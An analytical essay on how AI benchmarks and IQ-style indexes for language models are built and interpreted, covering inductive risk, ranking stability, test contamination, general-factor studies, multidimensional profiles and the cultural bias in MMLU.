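The question and the answer are harder to separate when somebody must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Any decision to accept a claim might be wrong, so how much evidence to demand depends on how bad the mistake would be. Philosophers call this the problem of *inductive risk*. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80 per cent may be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom may need 99 per cent or more.

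Suppose that approving a bad system is *C* times as costly as rejecting a good one, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Approval then has the lower expected cost if

P(the system is good) > C / (C + 1)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability just over 50 per cent is enough to justify approval. If wrong approval is 99 times worse, the probability must exceed 99 per cent. The test results help estimate the probability, but they contain no information about *C*.

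The same problem arises in deciding how many questions a test needs. If a system answers 299 independent, randomly chosen questions without a dangerous mistake, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of such mistakes is below 1 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, it must answer 459 without one. Whether the extra 160 questions are worth adding depends on how much harm a dangerous mistake could do.

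The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probabilities and leave the decision to people who know the consequences. This is good advice for benchmark makers, who usually cannot foresee every use of their scores, but it does not remove every judgement from the test. If half of a panel of chemists think an answer would help a poisoner, the grader must mark it as dangerous, mark it as safe or report it as disputed. Reporting the dispute leaves the choice to the user, whereas benchmark makers who publish a single percentage make that choice themselves.

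### Tests that change what they measure

An IQ test can help cause the result it predicts. If a school puts low scorers in a class that teaches less, they will probably do worse on the next test, and the first score will look accurate. California's special classes could easily have had this effect. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also mention stereotype threat, but it is a poorer example because recent experiments have found weak results.

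A low IQ score can discourage the person tested, whereas a low AI benchmark score can discourage researchers and their funders. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that in 1987 a US military benchmark for speech showed that the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods, a result that helped dry up funding. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar episode from around 2000, when researchers turned away from neural networks, now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, because a rival method, the support vector machine, looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time.

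That episode also counts against a simple story of lock-in, because a benchmark helped bring neural networks back into favour. In 2012 a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the field changed direction. Benchmarks may have delayed neural networks, but the networks also needed faster chips and larger datasets before they could win. Other methods may never have received enough investment to show how well they can work. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that nobody knows how good Bayesian models (which reason with explicit probabilities) would be after the same investment. That doubt is fair, but it isn't evidence that Bayesian models would have been as good as neural networks.

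### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues criticise benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities. Their title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which the monster Grover visits a museum of "everything in the whole wide world" and finds rooms such as the Carrot Room. They think ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, are much like the museum. ImageNet's categories range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then discarded many for practical reasons such as licences and awkward formats. Most of the final tasks asked a model to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences.

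Companies nevertheless treated success on such tests as a sign of much broader ability. When Microsoft's model DeBERTa beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI", although the model could not hold a conversation.

Raji and colleagues want researchers to build benchmarks for specific tasks with a known context, and to study broader abilities in other ways, such as by analysing errors or testing systems with deliberately difficult cases. They go too far when they argue that a finite dataset cannot measure a general ability. A small blood sample is finite too, and it tells a doctor a lot about the rest of the patient's blood. A finite benchmark can also measure something general if its results predict results elsewhere. GLUE's makers had given little reason to expect that, because they had not drawn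 their tasks systematically from any larger set.

### What rankings can show

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has studied how well benchmark results carry over to other data, accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that introduces his 2025 book of the same name, he lists narrow research aims, gaming, social bias and poor transfer to the real world, and writes, "All of this is true." But he also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they have been the main way the field advances.

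Hardt's main claim is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another while scores do not. The classic evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs to make new versions of the ImageNet test. On one version, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. On another, which allowed five guesses per picture, the top 13 models lost at most one point. The size of the drop evidently depended on how the researchers picked the photographs and counted the answers. The rankings were much steadier, and on the second version none of those 13 models moved by more than one place.

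Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is strong evidence about which designs learn best from pictures, but it doesn't show how well a finished model will handle unfamiliar pictures without retraining, which is what most buyers need to know. Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show whether the best model is accurate enough for identifying mushrooms to pick.

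Hardt does not think this stability has carried over to language models. One reason is that nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on, so a worse model may score higher because it was trained on more questions like those in the test. He proposes giving every model the same training for the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports his explanation. Model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, differed considerably at first but became much more alike after the models received equal training.

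Preparing models equally before a test suits a researcher who wants to know which one has more potential. A company that plans to use a model as it comes should prefer the one that is already better prepared. Whether to equalise preparation therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison, much as Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li would expect.

Hardt's other worry concerns benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding a weak model can change the order at the top. Suppose an evaluator ranks models by their average place on five tasks. Model A beats model B on three of them and loses on two. Then a weak model C joins:

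| | Place on three tasks | Place on two tasks | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C joins | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, before C joins | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, after C joins | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, after C joins | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

C comes last overall, but it moves A down a place on two tasks, so B takes the lead even though A's and B's answers have not changed. Averaging percentages instead of places would prevent this, but the tasks with the widest spread of scores would then have the most influence. Hardt says the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to such irrelevant changes.

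Hardt's argument from progress also has limits. AI advanced while researchers competed on benchmarks, but computing power and datasets also grew enormously, and Hardt calls the success of benchmarks a hindsight observation. Lotfi and colleagues add that this record of success comes from tasks whose right answers do not depend on who is judging. Whether a system is safe depends partly on criteria that people have to agree on, and nobody has shown that competing for higher scores works as well for judgments of that kind.

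### Where the comparison breaks down

A child who is put in the wrong class because of a bad test loses years of schooling. An undeserved low score doesn't wrong a model in this way, but it harms the model's developers, who may miss a contract, and users who end up with a worse system. If the test ignores a community's language, the whole community may get software that works badly for them.

This changes which ideas about fairness carry over to AI benchmarks. Cole's definition protected capable applicants, and a developer with a good product can object on similar grounds. But the objection that persuaded Congress in 1991 to ban separate scoring for groups of people has little force against giving different models different prompts.

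Models can also train on the test far more thoroughly than people can. Binet worried about parents who coached their children, but no parent could make a child memorise thousands of answers. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained BART, a small model from 2019, on public test questions. It scored 92.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 80.9 for the best model on a public leaderboard. *Made in Hungary* (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory, in which the makers of a Hungarian model, ChatPULI, put 7,344 prompts from a Hungarian benchmark into its training data. They disclosed this and credited the exposure with part of the model's improvement.

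AI models also have no natural population to sample. The publisher of an IQ test can recruit people of a certain age in a certain country, but there is no equivalent group of models that defines an average. A developer could shift the average score of released models by releasing ten near-copies of one system.

Some differences favour benchmarks. An evaluator can give a model the same test a thousand times, with no memory of earlier attempts, so chance variation in its answers is easy to measure. Researchers can also train two copies of a model on different data and compare them, whereas nobody could raise Terman's schoolchildren a second time to find out how much their upbringing contributed to their scores.

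Most of the lessons that carry over from IQ tests to AI benchmarks are about evidence. A score still needs validation for each use, and only outside evidence can reveal a fault that runs through the whole test. How much evidence is enough also depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, uses this point to explain why Raji's and Hardt's camps keep talking past each other. Researchers use a benchmark like a compass, to see whether they are heading in the right direction, and if it misleads them they usually lose only their own time. A regulator needs something more like a certificate, because the people harmed by a wrong approval had no say in it. A company can also try out a system on its own staff before relying on it, but a regulator often has to decide before anyone has used the system.

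## Can an AI system's ability be given as one number?

A single trustworthy number for each system's ability would make a regulator's job much easier when it has to approve a system before anyone has used it. Several organisations publish such numbers. Some of these numbers require only a sensible way of combining results, while others are valid only if one general ability underlies the results, which is a claim about the systems themselves.

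### Human IQ tests for AI models

Maxim Lott's website TrackingAI gives language models the Mensa Norway test, a public online IQ test of pattern puzzles. OpenAI's o1 solved 25 of the 35 puzzles in 2024, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Scores have risen a lot since then. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports a score of 150 for that model, while VentureBeat reports 145. The five-point difference matters on the human scale, where about 1 person in 740 scores at least 145 but only 1 in 2,300 scores at least 150. A test publisher would need a norm group of many thousands of people to tell the two levels apart.

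Because the puzzles are public, a model's training data may include them. Lott therefore wrote new questions and kept them offline. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on the Mensa test but 116 on the offline one. Among people, a score of 136 is in the top 1 per cent, while 116 is only in the top 15 per cent. Memorised answers could explain the gap, but so could harder questions or a different way of setting the average.

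If a model has not memorised the answers, an IQ score of 136 shows that it solved as many puzzles as a person with that IQ. But people care about IQ mainly because it predicts other things about a person, such as school grades. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can assume it makes similar predictions for a model. Test makers choose questions and interpret scores by studying how people answer, and a different kind of test-taker may reach the same answers by other means. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number, though a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

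The worked example checks measurement invariance with one personality-test item, about whether the test-taker is inventive. Among 470 people, the answers correlated 0.60 with open-mindedness, the trait the item targets, so the trait accounted for 36 per cent (0.60²) of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the correlation was 0.25, or 6 per cent of the variation, and the answers correlated about as strongly with neuroticism.

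This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 470 people had different personalities, whereas 100 runs of one model differ mostly by chance. If one person took the test 100 times, the answers might not follow the usual human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a single model as a population is disputable. Their main point still holds, because anyone who reads a model's IQ as human-like intelligence needs evidence that the test works for models as it does for people.

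Tests made for people can also leave out things that nearly all candidates can do. Bar examiners have little reason to check whether a candidate will make up court cases. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but Sühr and colleagues describe how a US judge punished three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated.

The unevenness shows when a model takes a whole battery of tests. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted parts of the Wechsler test for six models from 2023 and 2024. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory, but five of the six were below the 1st percentile for perceptual reasoning. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 145 for verbal comprehension and 81 for perceptual reasoning. Those scores average 113, which would suggest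 fairly high ability across the board to a reader used to human IQs.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built the AIQ Benchmark, which has 428 items in nine parts, because the models had hit both the top and the bottom of the human scale. People taking the Wechsler test have to remember at most nine digits, while AIQ uses sequences of up to 1,600. They describe AIQ as normalised against other models, but they report accuracies and odds rather than quotients. Gemini 3.1 Pro had over 50 times the odds of a correct answer that Gemini 1.5 Flash had. If Flash gets an item right half the time, Pro would get it right about 98 per cent of the time.

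AIQ also includes the same algebra puzzles in two forms, one in words and one as pictures of balanced scales. Successive Gemini models came close to mastering the written version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. Rare English words were no harder for the models than common ones. Norms based on models avoid comparing them with people, but these results give little reason to expect that one quotient would describe the models well.

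### Turning benchmark scores into IQ points

The entrepreneur Ryan Shea took another route with AI IQ, a website he launched in May 2026. It gives models an estimated IQ without giving them an IQ test. VentureBeat describes how the site converts results from 12 benchmarks into IQ points, sorts them into four dimensions and takes a plain average:

IQ = (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic) / 4

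AI IQ converts benchmark results into IQ scores using what it calls "hand-calibrated difficulty curves". Someone has to decide, for instance, whether solving 40 per cent of a set of research-level mathematics problems is worth 120 points or 135. On a human IQ test, the score is set by comparison with a norm group. AI IQ has no such group, so its score of 136 for GPT-5.5 does not mean that the model did better than 99 per cent of any population, even though the site plots the scores on a bell curve.

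The lack of a norm group is easiest to see at the lower end of the scale. AI IQ puts GPT-4 Turbo at about 75, which is around the 5th percentile for people. On the adapted Wechsler test, the same model scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and below the 1st for perceptual reasoning. The score of 75 reflects how Shea drew the curves and which hard benchmarks he picked.

The curves for benchmarks that Shea considers easy, or likely to have leaked into training data, have lower ceilings. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on a guess about how much each benchmark has leaked, and the same guess applies to developers who trained on the questions and to those who carefully removed them.

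A plain average treats the four dimensions as equally important. Two of them are mathematics and programming, and none covers memory or everyday language. The site later added a fifth dimension. If a model scored 130 on each of the first four and 110 on the fifth, its average would have dropped from 130 to 126 even though its answers stayed the same.

Many models have no results for some benchmarks. AI IQ requires scores in at least two of the original four dimensions and replaces missing scores with low estimates. This stops a developer from raising a model's IQ by publishing only its best results. It can also make a model from a small laboratory look weak when nobody has tested it properly.

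The site also gives each model an "EQ", for emotional intelligence. Half of it comes from human votes and half from EQ-Bench 3, in which a Claude model judges the answers. Because Claude may favour its own family, AI IQ deducts 200 points from every Anthropic model's EQ-Bench rating before converting it. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 200 points above another should win about 76 per cent of their comparisons, so the deduction treats an Anthropic model that wins at that rate as equal to its opponent. The site is unusually open about the problem, but a flat deduction assumes that the judge's bias is the same for every Anthropic model. Having several companies' models judge the same answers would give some evidence of how large the bias is.

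VentureBeat's reporter calls IQ a metaphor here, which is probably the best defence of the site. As a metaphor, an IQ score only has to put models in a sensible order. Some users said the order matched their experience, and that a chart was easier to follow than another table of benchmark results. That may be good enough for a quick look at the market.

The site's single score is not good enough for a contract that requires "an AI IQ of at least 130". In May 2026 the site had Opus 4.7 at about 132 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 131. If redrawing the curves raised Gemini by five points relative to Opus in one of the four dimensions, the two would change places. The site shows the shape of its curves but does not publish the exact conversions or the raw data as open datasets, so outsiders cannot easily check how often this would happen.

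### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI does without hand-drawn curves. It calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with *item response theory* (IRT), a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. The Rasch model is the simplest member of the family. Epoch treats each whole benchmark as if it were one item and adds a slope:

performance = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

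Here *C* is the AI model's capability (its ECI score) and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, at 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI of visual puzzles.

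| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. The score is 20 per cent when α(C − D) is −1.39 and 80 per cent when it is +1.39, so *C* has to rise by 2.77/α to move the score from 20 to 80 per cent.

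A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the available results, along with a range of uncertainty for each. Unlike a plain average, this method does not require models to take the same tests. An old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale if other models took both the old and new benchmarks. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near 0 or 100 per cent give little information about ability.

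The formula depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, multiplied by α, so it does not determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Epoch AI sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On that scale, o3 scores 147.1 and o1 scores 142.7, a lead of 4.4 points. If Epoch AI had set the two anchors at 100 and 200, the same lead would be 22 points. Although the scores look like IQs, 100 does not represent the average person.

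It is disputed whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability. Epoch AI writes that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ.

Some algebra supports him. Replace *C* and *D* with A = e^(C/10) and B = e^(D/10), and write the formula as

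performance = A^(10α) / (A^(10α) + B^(10α))

Every expected score stays exactly the same on the new scale, so no benchmark result can show which scale is right. But on the new scale, the step from 140 to 150 is 2.7 times as large as the step from 130 to 140. An outside measure can give the points some practical meaning. When Epoch launched the index, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the METR Time Horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long people need to do them.

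The most important assumption is that each model has only one *C*. If one model has a higher *C* than another, the formula gives it a higher expected score on every benchmark. If a model excels at chemistry and is poor at everything else, the formula can represent it only as a weak model that did well in chemistry by chance. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores, and publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model can have 155 overall and 160 for mathematics, meaning its mathematics results are what Epoch would expect from a model with an overall score of 160.

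The fitted slopes in Epoch's index act much like weights, although Epoch does not set them by hand. If two benchmarks are equally noisy and a model scores about 50 per cent on both, the influence of each result on *C* grows roughly with the square of the benchmark's slope. ARC-AGI would then count about seven times as much as WeirdML. Benchmarks whose results agree with the others tend to get steep slopes, while those that rank models differently tend to get shallow slopes or a large allowance for noise. This is reasonable if a benchmark that disagrees with the others is a poor measure of general ability. But if it measures a separate ability that a hospital needs, the index will mostly treat that ability as noise.

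The published ranges do not cover this kind of error. Epoch AI gives o1 a 90 per cent range of 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro a range of 142.6 to 147.3 around a score of 144.6. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, there is about an 88 per cent chance that Gemini's capability is higher, but that figure assumes both models have a single capability to compare.

### An index that needs no general ability

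Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a simpler kind of index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories. These are the weights in version 5.0.1:

| Category | Evaluations and their share of the total |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
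| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Although the categories count equally, the weight of a single task varies widely. One AA-Briefcase task counts about 22 times as much as one AutomationBench-AA task, partly because AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks and AutomationBench-AA has 657. This is defensible, since the Briefcase tasks come from simulated office projects that last several weeks, but it is a judgement about which work matters. The company also gives only 5 per cent of the total to avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false answers. A model that cuts its hallucination rate from 60 to 20 per cent gains two points, slightly less than it would gain by raising its FrontierCode score by 14 percentage points. A medical publisher would surely prefer the fall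 in hallucinations.

Like AI IQ, Artificial Analysis has to deal with AI judges that may favour models from their own family. For AA-Briefcase, it uses panels of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and splits the checks and comparisons evenly among them. This should reduce the effect of any favouritism, but does not measure it.

Sühr and colleagues explain a distinction from measurement theory that separates this index from Epoch's. In a *reflective* model, a hidden quality produces the scores, as Epoch supposes general capability does. In a *formative* model, such as this index, the weighted scores make up the quality. A decathlon total is formative because adding up the points for the shot put and the 1,500 metres doesn't require assuming that a single athletic ability exists.

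A formative index can therefore remain valid even if AI systems prove to have many unrelated abilities. It cannot be false in the way Epoch's formula can, but its weights can be wrong for a particular buyer. Mistral Large 4, for example, has a total of 26.0. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists its category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for the general category, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A law firm that gave knowledge work 70 per cent of the weight and each other category 10 per cent would get a total of 34.8, while a laboratory that gave science 70 per cent would get 18.2. Artificial Analysis says that its index may not apply directly to every use, but calling the total "intelligence" encourages readers to overlook that limit.

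### Is there a general factor in AI models?

Whether one *C* is enough depends partly on how closely benchmarks agree. Researchers have examined this with the methods that Spearman and his successors used on human tests. Burnell and colleagues made an early attempt with 29 language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The tasks correlated 0.56 on average, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to describe the results.

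Later studies found a stronger common factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reported one across 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across 156. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models with complete results on five well-known benchmarks. Epoch examined the data behind its own index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

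| Study | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | dozens | about 50% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because each depends partly on how many benchmarks the study used. If every pair of benchmarks correlates 0.5, one component accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in five benchmarks but only 51 per cent in forty. Even so, the studies all found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and benchmarks on different subjects correlated about as strongly as benchmarks on the same subject.

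Epoch also found a weaker pattern, of only borderline statistical significance. Some models were good at working as agents but poor at vision and mathematics, while others had the opposite profile. The models at one extreme were all Claudes and those at the other were all from OpenAI, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness".

In the same essay, Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

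The difference matters a great deal to a regulator because, in the deep world, a high score on tested tasks is good evidence about untested ones. In the contingent world, the score mainly shows what the developer has worked on, and a model could be excellent at everything in the index but very poor at a task outside it. The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. A better test would be whether the general factor predicts success on an unusual task that no developer had prepared for. But outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they can rarely be sure that a task is unusual.

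### How the choice of models can create a factor

A strong common factor can also come from comparing old models with new ones. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| Q | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| R | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| S | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, mathematics and writing scores have a correlation of 0.95, and one component accounts for 97 per cent of the variation. Yet within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing. This component distinguishes the 2025 models from the 2023 models very well, but it is useless for choosing between R and S.

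Psychologists would have the same problem if they tested children aged 4 to 14 together without adjusting for age: vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size. IQ norms avoid this by comparing children of the same age, but AI indexes usually put all models on one scale, regardless of release date.

Krakauer tried to allow for the mixing of model generations by subtracting the average improvement over time from each benchmark. The common factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so mixing generations had inflated the factor but did not account for all of it. However, the sample had only 19 models, and subtracting a linear trend leaves other differences between them in place. For instance, a company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will usually do better at nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable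 numbers inside a model, scored higher on the general factor, though with diminishing returns. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the factor may largely reflect how much computing power was used in training.

That would not make it meaningless. As with human *g*, the correlations do not show whether computing power produces one general ability or improves many unrelated skills at once.

Selecting only the best models has the opposite effect. Their scores are close together, so correlations between benchmarks shrink even if a general ability exists, just as height is a weak predictor of who will score most among professional basketball players. The right sample depends on the purpose. A historian of AI can reasonably include everything since 2019, but a buyer choosing between this year's leading systems needs to know how strongly benchmark scores correlate among those systems.

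Krakauer argues that the factor is weakening. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 on. With so few later models, the drop could easily be chance.

Krakauer also removed the common factor and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialised abilities. But with five benchmarks that contribute almost equally to the factor, this average has to be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. Once the factor is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a positive score on one benchmark requires a negative score on at least one other. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

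The number of models in a study can be misleading too. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a handful of originals. Counting fifty versions of the same model as fifty independent models makes a result look far more certain than it is.

### How the choice of tasks changes the answer

The number of factors also depends on which benchmarks the researcher includes. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) shows this well. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, analysed the answers of 100 openly available language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It used a version of IRT that allows several abilities. With two abilities, the usual formula is

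P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the question depends on each, and *d* is its difficulty. Suppose one model has abilities of 2 and −1, and another has −1 and 2. On a question with *d* = 0 that depends only on θ₁, with a₁ = 1, they succeed 88 and 27 per cent of the time. On a question that depends only on θ₂ the figures swap. One capability score cannot describe such a pair, because it has to place one model above the other on both questions or call them equal.

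The analysts did not tell the program what each benchmark was meant to measure, but the two main dimensions it produced matched general reasoning and safety. HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, had an absolute correlation of 0.90 with the safety dimension. BBQ, the social bias benchmark, correlated 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety, which agrees with the earlier comparison of 56 benchmarks.

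WMDP tests models for dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent, and models score better if they refuse or fail to supply it. Its scores correlated −0.89 with reasoning, so models that reasoned better generally scored worse. A developer who averaged WMDP into a safety index would partly reward models for being less capable. That may be right for estimating how much harm a model could help somebody do, but it is wrong for estimating how well the model refuses harmful requests.

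Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from Ai2's own set of safety tests, so it is not very surprising that safety emerged as a dimension. The analysts could not have found it with only the six reasoning benchmarks. Ai2 says a different mixture might produce different dimensions. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

A plain average is enough for someone who only wants to rank models on more questions of the same kind. It did slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their success on randomly chosen new questions. BenchMIRT was better at predicting whether a model would answer a new question correctly. Its predictions were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a method that used only the model's average on the benchmark.

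### Profiles instead of totals

The more ambitious alternative is to publish a profile of the system's abilities. The ADeLe Team argued in *Nature* in 2026 that an average score is informative only if the test questions resemble the work the system will do. It was fair to assume this resemblance when each system did one job, but people now use the same language model for tax questions and bedtime stories.

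ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates every question on 18 scales, each measuring how much the question demands of an ability, such as attention or reasoning, or of knowledge in a particular field. A language model assigns the ratings using written guidelines. The model under test then gets a score on each scale, equal to the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Each of the 18 scores is defined like Epoch's *C*, which equals *D* when the expected score is 50 per cent. If a model fails a set of medical questions, its profile can suggest whether it lacks medical knowledge or has difficulty with long chains of reasoning.

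Epoch infers difficulty from the results of the models tested on a benchmark, but ADeLe fixes its levels in advance, so adding fifty near-copies of one model does not change what a level means. But ADeLe's profiles depend on the people who chose the 18 scales and wrote the guidelines, and on the language model that applies them. If that model misrates how much reasoning a question needs, every profile will contain the error.

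A profile also leaves the buyer with more work than a single number does. A town council that wants software to answer letters has to decide which of the profile's 18 scales matter for that task, and it may not have anyone who can. If the council can afford only one of two systems with different strengths, it still has to weigh those strengths against each other, though it can do so with its own letters in mind.

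## Whose language and culture do AI benchmarks assume?

If some of the town's residents write to the council in Bengali, a profile based on English questions may not show how well the software will answer them. Benchmark makers usually cover other languages by translating an English test, which keeps the original topics and answer key. A low score in Bengali can mean that the model is poor at Bengali, the translation is poor, or the questions were about American law.

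### What MMLU asks about

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. Developers often use machine translations of it to show how well a model works in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) checked how many of its questions depend on knowing a particular culture. They drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in all. Their 200 annotators judged whether answering correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. At least three annotators reviewed each question, and it counted as culturally sensitive if half or more of them said it required one of these kinds of knowledge.

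This applied to 792 questions, or 28 per cent. Among the questions that required knowledge of a region, 64.5 per cent concerned North America and 20.4 per cent Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5 per cent of the culture labels and African cultures for 1.1 per cent. The 28 per cent comes from a sample in which every subject counts equally, but MMLU has many more questions on some subjects than on others, so the share in the full test could differ.

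The sensitive questions are concentrated in a few fields, making up 442 of the 650 humanities questions but only 23 of the 950 in science, technology and mathematics. All 50 questions on "moral scenarios" count as sensitive because their instructions specify US moral standards. Stating the standard makes them easier to defend than, for example, an accounting question that relied on American law without mentioning it would be.

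Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, on the culturally sensitive questions, and on the remaining questions. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the sensitive questions, by a total of 7.3 places, and 3.4 changed rank on the remaining questions, by a total of 3.7 places. The average model therefore moved about half a place on the sensitive questions, although the largest shift, in Malagasy, was five places.

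Some of this difference would appear even if culture had no effect. The culture-free questions make up 72 per cent of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the ranking on the whole. The sensitive set is smaller, so rankings based on it vary more by chance. For a model that gets 70 per cent right, the standard error is about 1.6 points on 792 questions and 1.0 on 2,058. The humanities also supply 56 per cent of the sensitive questions and 10 per cent of the others, so a model that is better at history than at algebra could rank higher on the sensitive set for that reason alone. Ranking the models on random sets of 792 questions would show how much movement to expect from chance.

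Whether a benchmark question about American history is a flaw depends on what people claim the score measures. The question is fair in a test of what American students learn, and an American law firm may want a model that knows American law. It becomes a flaw when a developer translates it into Swahili and presents the result as a measure of the model's general knowledge or its usefulness to people in Tanzania. Readers can't tell from MMLU's name, which stands for "massive multitask language understanding", that it is safer to interpret its scores narrowly.

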